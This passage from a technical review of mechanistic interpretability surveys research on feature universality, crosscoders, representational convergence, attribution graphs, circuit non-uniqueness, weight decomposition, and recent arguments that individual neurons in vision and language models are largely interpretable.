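The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning. Some responded to individual letters of the alphabet (18 of the 26), and others to tokens that follow a comma, positions in the text, or places in Canada or Japan.

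Some patterns recurred in all five copies, even where individual neurons might not have. After about the middle of each network, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became more common. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them.

Gurnee and colleagues saw the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. It is weaker evidence against universal *features*, because their method may find no match if one copy stores a feature in a single neuron and another spreads it over ten. Li and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers in 2015, with groups of neurons spanning the same subspace along different axes.

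### Comparing features with a shared dictionary

Sparse autoencoders could in principle find features that don't line up with neurons, but two dictionaries trained on the same network often contain different features. So if researchers trained a separate dictionary on each of two models, they couldn't tell which differences came from the models.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 as a way around this. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, using the same text. Each latent has a single strength but a separate direction for each model. The models share a latent if its directions for both have substantial length. If the length is close to zero for one model, the latent seems to belong only to the other.

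The sparsity penalty can create false differences between models. In the original version, it is proportional to a latent's strength times the summed lengths of its two decoder vectors. As in an ordinary autoencoder, this shrinks the latent's contribution to each model by *λ*/2, stopping at zero. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the activations of a chat model and 0.15 to those of the base model it came from. With *λ* = 0.4, the crosscoder records 0.8 and 0, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model. The penalty also does not favor representing a shared concept with one latent, because two latents, one for each model, incur the same penalty.

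In 2025 Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that many latents that seemed unique to a chat model were artefacts of these kinds. They got better results with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents, so a shared concept takes up one place instead of two. Some latents still appeared to be specific to the chat model, including ones related to false information and refusing requests.

These results make the two models look more alike than they did with the first crosscoders. But a chat model starts from the base model's weights, so their shared features aren't evidence that independently trained networks would learn the same ones.

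### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The boldest claim of universality concerns whole representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared this model to Plato's ideal reality, and images and text to the shadows in his cave. One reason to expect convergence is that the more tasks a network must do well, the fewer representations suit all of them.

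One study compared vision models with language models by giving the vision model a set of images and the language model their captions. For each pair, it found the image's ten nearest neighbours among the images and the caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher when compared with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

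*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Several standard measures compare all the distances at once and give wider networks higher scores even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs to try. More capable models are usually wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to see how high a score chance could produce, and rescaled the real scores accordingly.

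The correlation between a language model's capability and one widely used measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues proposed calling this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

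*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between language models' capability and their agreement with vision models didn't extend to newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions that Huh and colleagues had used. It rose to 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with performance on maths problems, although Huh and colleagues had found a link there.

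For comparison, Herbst and colleagues found that the best match between the language model Qwen3-8B and the vision model DINOv3 on the Wikipedia data scored 0.14. With better captions, some pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together. Two language models, Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, scored about 0.5, so even though both work with text, they disagree on about half of an input's nearest neighbours.

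Similarity scores based on nearest neighbours can also miss important details. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) tested whether such scores can distinguish matching pairs of images and captions from mismatched ones. They could when the mismatch was obvious, but not when the wrong caption had the same general meaning and differed only in its details.

Scale will probably not close the remaining gap. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become. Huh and colleagues cited work in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough to caption images. Both results can be right, because a caption needs only part of the information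 in an image. Huh and colleagues themselves warned that different senses capture different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### What carries over to the next network

The claim that different networks learn the same things holds only in part, and how far it holds depends on what is compared. Capable networks tend to overlap partly in which inputs they represent as similar. Small networks trained on the same arithmetic task often learn solutions from one family, but which ones they learn varies with the random seed. Individual neurons rarely match exactly, even between copies of one model trained on the same data.

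Chughtai and colleagues thought a "periodic table" of features might still exist in this weaker form, as a list of elements from which each network takes some. Olah had also expected universality to hold to some extent, and valued each recurring feature as a starting point for studying new models. With such a list, researchers would know what to look for in a new network, but not what it contains. Someone who has taken apart one modular-addition network knows to look for circles in the next, but still has to find out which circles it uses and which neurons read them.

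## Whether features and circuits explain what a network computes

The clock and pizza algorithms both start from numbers on a circle, so finding the circle in a network isn't enough to determine how the network adds. *Zoom In* proposed getting from features to the algorithm by reading the weights that connect the features.

A list of active features can't show how a model reaches its answer, even to a simple question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a dictionary's latents for Dallas, Texas and Austin are all active. The model might get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, and the Texas latent is active only because the text is about Texas. The list is the same in both cases. Replacing Texas with California inside the model would distinguish them, because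 only the two-step method would then produce a different capital.

In InceptionV1, the features were neurons, so researchers could look up the weight between two of them. Sparse autoencoder latents have no such weights between them. One latent feeds into thousands of neurons, each neuron applies its nonlinear function to everything it receives, and the next latent depends on their combined output.

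### Attribution graphs

A transcoder avoids this by approximating a whole MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few latents' directions. The latents replace the neurons, so one can calculate a weight from any latent to any later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty.

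The resulting replacement model only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The original got all of these prompts right without being very confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore added error nodes, which correct the transcoder's error at each layer and token. They also held the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original model.

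The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but only because the error nodes make up the difference. It is also linear between latents, so the input to a latent *t* is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes *s*:

contribution of *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The full graph can have millions of them, so the researchers remove the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar latents by hand.

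Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on the Dallas prompt. Their graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. They tested the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents, left the "say a capital" latents largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step, alongside a shortcut.

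Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The predictions can fail in simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit of the correct answer, 95, and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

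### What the graphs miss

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that an attention head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

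Error nodes can also hide important steps, because the graph doesn't show what produces them. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused.

A more basic worry is that a transcoder can match a layer's output while computing it differently. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the corrected copy and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers, and larger dictionaries didn't help. The cross-layer design may add to the problem. On a prompt about capitals, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another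 over several layers. The cross-layer graph was shorter and easier to read, but it didn't show this reinforcement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) likewise distinguishes reconstructing a layer's output from replacing the model, and finds that transcoders are worse replacements than simplified versions of the model's own neurons.

All these graphs describe single prompts, whereas *Zoom In* aimed to read an algorithm from the weights, which are the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues also tried reading the weights. They listed the strongest connections of a latent that predicts the names of games, and many led to latents with no clear relation to games. They attributed this to interference. More of the connections made sense once they favored connections between latents that fire together, but this correction uses data about activations, so the weights alone weren't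 enough. It also tends to miss inhibition, because a latent that reliably suppresses another never fires alongside it. The weights were much easier to read when the researchers kept only latents active on two-digit addition.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Suppose these problems were solved and a circuit reproduced a behaviour perfectly. It might still not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as

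(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)

(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

The researchers tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then listed the logic gates that each subnetwork's neurons could be computing, given their activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

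They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations but didn't solve the problem.

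The counts show that the usual tests are too weak to single out one explanation, not that the XOR network computes its answer in 45,543 ways. The whole network runs in one way, and anyone can read its weights. A subnetwork that still works when the rest is removed may not be what the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

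Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each still got every test sentence right when all connections outside it were set to zero.

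Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid realisation among many. Alternatively, the search may partly create the circuits it finds, since it can select from more than 30,000 connections. Deleting either circuit left GPT-2 with about 46% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though over 90% of the other circuit remained. So neither circuit is simply a backup for the other.

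Circuits that look different can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but the connections found for one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that used two different rules.

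A model may use more than one mechanism for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task explained the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

Narrower questions can have a single answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the same naming task. They replaced the heads' activations with those from a second prompt and checked whether the model switched to the second prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads. In each of five models with the same design but different random seeds, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough, although some of these models needed three heads under a stricter threshold. He, Wu and colleagues also worked out how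 many experiments such a claim requires, and they certified 220 of 223 claims about larger models. Knowing which heads carry an answer still leaves much of how the model works it out unexplained.

### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers want to take apart a network's weights rather than its activations, because the weights do the computing and the activations are the results. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of three related methods. The method treats all of the network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors called parameter components. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A component can involve many neurons or several layers, so the method doesn't assume that neurons or single directions are the right parts to divide a network into.

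The first method estimated which components mattered for an input, added up the most important ones and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Its tests were on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trained a second network to predict which parts an input needs and checked the predictions by switching off the other parts at random. It also used smaller pieces, called subcomponents, which are cheaper to store. Each belongs to one weight matrix, reads the input along one direction *V* and writes along another direction *U*:

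*W* ≈ Σ *UV*ᵀ

For example, a subcomponent with *V* = (1, 1) and *U* = (2, 0) reads 3 + 1 = 4 from the input (3, 1) and writes 4 × (2, 0) = (8, 0). On the input (1, −1) it reads 0 and writes nothing, so switching it off makes no difference.

The third method is VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 for every token. If a subcomponent's importance is 0, the output should stay the same whether it is fully on, fully off or anything in between. Training keeps the importances low while an adversary looks for the combination of settings that changes the output most.

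This requirement rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Suppose a decomposition had a separate component for each training text, which produced the right output for that text. It would work perfectly with all the other components off, but it wouldn't explain how the network computes that output. If the adversary can switch the other components back on, their outputs interfere and the decomposition fails.

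The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents. Training used about 10,000 of them, and each token needed 205 on average. In further runs, they varied the limit from half to four times its original size, and the number of subcomponents in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. This suggests that VPD avoids the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders.

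The decomposition is still rough. With every subcomponent on, the model predicted text almost as well as the original model. With only the important ones on, it did as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. The protection against cheating also has limits. The adversary did moderate damage in 20 search steps, but by 160 steps it had ruined the predictions by changing only supposedly unimportant parts.

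In one example, the model has to predict the closing bracket after "< u , v". A graph of 14 subcomponents predicts it correctly when everything else is turned off, so it would pass a test of accuracy alone, but it fails completely against the adversary. The graph does contain parts that matter, since removing two of its subcomponents from the full model cut the bracket's probability from 55% to 5%.

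Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model turned emoticons into surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they picked a favourable case.

Even a perfect set of subcomponents would not specify the algorithm a network runs. Bushnaq and colleagues connect their subcomponents in attribution graphs, and they stress that a graph shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another, not the function that relates them. The graph alone is therefore not enough to calculate the model's output. They have only begun to study how subcomponents interact inside the neurons' nonlinear functions, and they haven't yet tried the method on a large model.

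### What the basic unit is

Researchers also have to decide which subcomponents belong to the same mechanism. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner found that grouping subcomponents that matter on the same inputs recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks almost perfectly. This method also worked best of those compared on the 67-million-parameter model, but it did no better than chance on another set of artificial decompositions.

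*mech interp is not pre paradigmatic*, a LessWrong post, says the founding claim changed from "features are the fundamental unit" to "mechanisms are the fundamental unit". The second claim is not much more settled than the first. Bushnaq and colleagues say they start without strong assumptions about what a mechanism is, and add that one would first have to accept that large networks have mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues still work with features, but call them the basic units only as a hypothesis. They admit that their notion of a feature is fuzzy and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term choice.

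It is also unsettled how large the units of a circuit should be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits at two scales in five language models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples of a task, but removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing that unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but varied from example to example.

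## Re-examining the case against neurons

Researchers built transcoders because they thought neurons were too muddled to serve as the parts of a circuit. Some researchers never accepted this. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published automated descriptions of when the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fire. The lab followed with work on circuits in November 2025. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder latents. Tracing a behaviour through neurons therefore shouldn't involve many more parts than tracing it through latents.

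The method relies on gradients. If a neuron has an activation of 3, and raising it by 1 would raise the score of the answer "Austin" by 0.2, the neuron gets credit for adding about 0.6 to that score. The method needs no second network, whose dictionary could leave something out. But a gradient is accurate only for small changes, so researchers still have to check the result by switching neurons off.

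This removed a practical reason for abandoning neurons. The original reason was that neurons seemed to combine unrelated things, and in October 2026 one of the people who had made that argument withdrew it.

### A second reading of the car and the dogs

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in which a car detector feeds apparent dog neurons. They thought the network was storing information about cars in dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Suppose a car excites two dog neurons, while any dog excites only one, and each excited neuron has an activation of 1. A later neuron could add the two activations and subtract 1, which gives 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. If the network uses superposition here, something downstream should do a calculation of this kind, but Cammarata now reports that nothing uses the combination.

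*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the dog neurons in InceptionV1. The original labels relied on images generated to excite each neuron. Because the model's training data contains far more dogs than cars, the generated images tended to drift towards dogs and stay there. The team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections, and concluded that the neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera.

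In this account, the signal from the supposed dog neurons does reach later car neurons as well as dog neurons. Under superposition, that signal would be enough to tell a car from a dog, but Cammarata reads it as indicating only that whatever is in the picture faces the camera.

Cammarata never saw another circuit like this one and knows of no published example, so a very influential piece of evidence for superposition in a real network was a single case. Losing it doesn't count against superposition elsewhere, for which researchers have other evidence.

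Cammarata also reinterprets 4e:55, the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. *Zoom In* had rejected the idea that the neuron detects something common to both, because the generated images showed separate cat and car details. Cammarata's team attributes the whiskers and fur in those images to the same fault. They adjusted the image-generation procedure to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what suppresses the neuron. They now think it detects a V shape. Fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

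One can find something in common between almost any two objects after the fact, so the cats and cars are poor evidence for the V. The flames and water jets are better evidence, because nobody would expect a cat-and-car neuron to respond to them. The neuron also responds to cat legs, which fit the V less obviously.

### Why InceptionV1's last layer was unreadable

Two reinterpreted examples can't explain a whole layer of baffling neurons. According to 高, researchers used to estimate that people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow".

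InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information can't bypass a layer on its way to later ones. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes how Cammarata trained InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt, a newer design with residual connections, on the same data at a similar size. People could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer.

This is better evidence than the two examples, since limited capacity can't explain the difference if network size and data stayed the same. The last layer of an image classifier is a favourable place to look, though, because its neurons feed directly into labels that people chose. Cammarata says the rest of the network is broadly interpretable too, and that this held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a larger one several neurons each cover some of them.

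Cammarata then tried to force superposition to appear. He cut the layer mixed3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing in unrelated features, each of these ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, all ten were interpretable and detected broader categories. One responded to curves and rings, replacing the ten separate curve detectors, and two responded to round things.

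The experiment shows that a network can cope with a severe shortage by generalising. It is a weaker test of superposition than it looks, because the toy models predict superposition mainly for features that are rarely active. Curves are common (detector 3b:379 fires on about 11% of image patches), whereas a language model has to handle many much rarer things, such as the names of minor characters in novels.

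高 also reports that features extracted with sparse autoencoders responded to a range of inputs several times as broad as the original neurons did. If so, the autoencoders worsened the lack of selectivity they were meant to fix. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, by contrast, a rater found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons.

### Neurons with offshoots

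Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and, as it grows, comes to detect related things too. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another illustration is a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, balls, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

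Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would correctly call that neuron polysemantic by the usual definition, but Cammarata argues that the combination isn't arbitrary. Under superposition, a network could have combined its features in many other ways that work almost as well, so knowing one thing a neuron responds to tells you almost nothing about the rest, whereas if its responses develop from one another, each helps you predict the others.

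A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, which makes this kind of explanation risky. Cammarata can now partly guard against this by watching neurons grow during training. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", the explanation would be wrong. He says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1.

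To apply the idea to language models, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Neurons in many modern models have two sets of input weights. One set produces a gate *g*, the other a value *u*, and the activation is

SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + e^(−*g*))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. With *g* = 3, the neuron outputs about 5.7 if *u* is 2 and about −5.7 if *u* is −2. With *g* = −6, it outputs almost nothing in either case. A neuron can therefore fire strongly in two directions, called poles, and each pole can have its own meaning.

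In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

He also explains at length why nobody should lean too hard on these numbers:

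- Counting weaker activations adds related meanings. The Titanic neuron fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines.
- It matters whether "weak" means a low percentile of the neuron's activations or a small fraction of its maximum.
- What counts as one job is a choice. An auditor could treat similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two.
- The tool makes mistakes. It reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron that often turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", because it only looked at the text that came before.

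In smaller samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata found no arbitrary mixtures in about 97% of neurons, counting only strong activations. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

The 90% figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project found interpretable by its most generous measure. DeepTech深科技 points out that the two studies used different models, tools and standards. Neurons that are easier to interpret, better tools and a looser definition could each account for part of the increase.

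### How much of a neuron's activity matters

A researcher can ignore weak activations only if the model hardly uses them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of a layer's many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each pass through the model raised its loss by 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

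The silenced neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. The 2.9% rise in loss is also larger than it sounds, since doubling training compute typically lowers a language model's loss by only a few percent. Still, the finding reduces part of the worry about weak, off-topic firing, because most of that firing has little effect on the model's predictions on average.

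inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether this holds for other models. They took 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In all four families of ordinary, single-MLP models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed went up.

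| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Examining 286,000 neurons for one minute each would take about 200 days without a break, for a single token. A researcher studying one behaviour can ignore most of them, as Arora and colleagues' circuits suggest, but anyone who wants a complete account can't. The rising numbers measure sparsity and don't show that individual neurons get harder to read. inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

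They also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but removed none from a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

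The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert that receives only certain kinds of token will have neurons that respond only to those. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

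### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues also studied what neurons do in circuits. When a neuron fired, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones it affected, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Others were genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes the test easy. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to "tornado". A description that mentioned only Colorado would still do well, because few random passages mention tornadoes.

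Highly accurate predictions can also include many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and a model predicts correctly 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 passages, the model would flag about 51, but the neuron would fire on only one of them.

A harder test of an explanation includes passages that nearly fit it. DeepTech深科技 reports such a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. An agent used each explanation to write new text that should activate the neuron and similar text that shouldn't. Among the explanations the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the examples meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. In Huang and colleagues' earlier test, the rate was 64% for phrases written to fit the best-scoring 0.6% of explanations for GPT-2 XL. The procedures differ, but this looks like progress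 because the newer sample wasn't limited to the best explanations.

Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to replace neurons. They deleted a neuron, had a model simulate its activation on each token from the description alone, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage they considered restorable. For example, if deleting a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and they considered 0.08 of that restorable, a score of 73% would mean repairing about 0.06. This test is more demanding than predicting whether a neuron fires, because the simulated activations have to be useful to the rest of the model.

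Agents could even write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do with a badly wrong description of a neuron, but it tests the description only at the neuron's strongest activations.

Random directions are another necessary baseline. In BERT, annotators saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for single coordinates. A good description of a neuron is evidence that neurons are special only if the same agents, with the same effort, do worse on random directions. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline when they analyze neurons' roles, but the 95% figure compares one kind of text with another, not neurons with other directions.

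The choice of text may matter most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so its explanations should work on unfamiliar inputs. The post suggests testing them on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should help you predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Knowing that a neuron fires on Colorado may add little when the prompt is visibly about Colorado.

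### Judging neurons by what they write

All these descriptions are based on what makes a neuron fire. But each MLP neuron affects the residual stream only by adding its activation times a fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore asked what neurons add to the stream.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this with negative activations, which subtract its output vector. Choi and colleagues' automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

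Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into something a person can partly interpret, usually token probabilities. With the J-lens, neurons that look mixed from the input side can have a single function on the output side, which is part of why Shone and Dunlap so rarely found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once.

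They also tested two other objections to neurons. The first was that representations change from layer to layer, so a neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 20 would encode information differently. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. This was true, since the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still understand how the model recalled it.

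This fits Linsefors's view that transformers compress features in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. However, looking only at outputs can make a neuron seem simpler than it is. The "John" neuron has one output, but predicting when it will produce that output still requires knowing about both the software and the Gospel.

A neuron can also seem to have a dramatic effect when researchers exaggerate its output. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were up to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream at that point, far more than a single neuron would normally add. Such a reply shows what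 the model does under an extreme disturbance, which may have little to do with the neuron's usual job. Testing equally strong pushes along random directions would help to separate the neuron's specific effect from the effect of any large disturbance.

### Detecting, steering and auditing

If neurons have interpretable functions, they should be useful without the training that probes and sparse autoencoders require. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings.

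The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoder latents similarly underperformed linear probes, which also learn from labels. A classifier is still the better choice when labels are available, while neurons are more attractive when nobody has collected examples of the problem.

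Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons therefore compare well with sparse autoencoder latents at steering, since the latents did poorly at it in *AxBench*.

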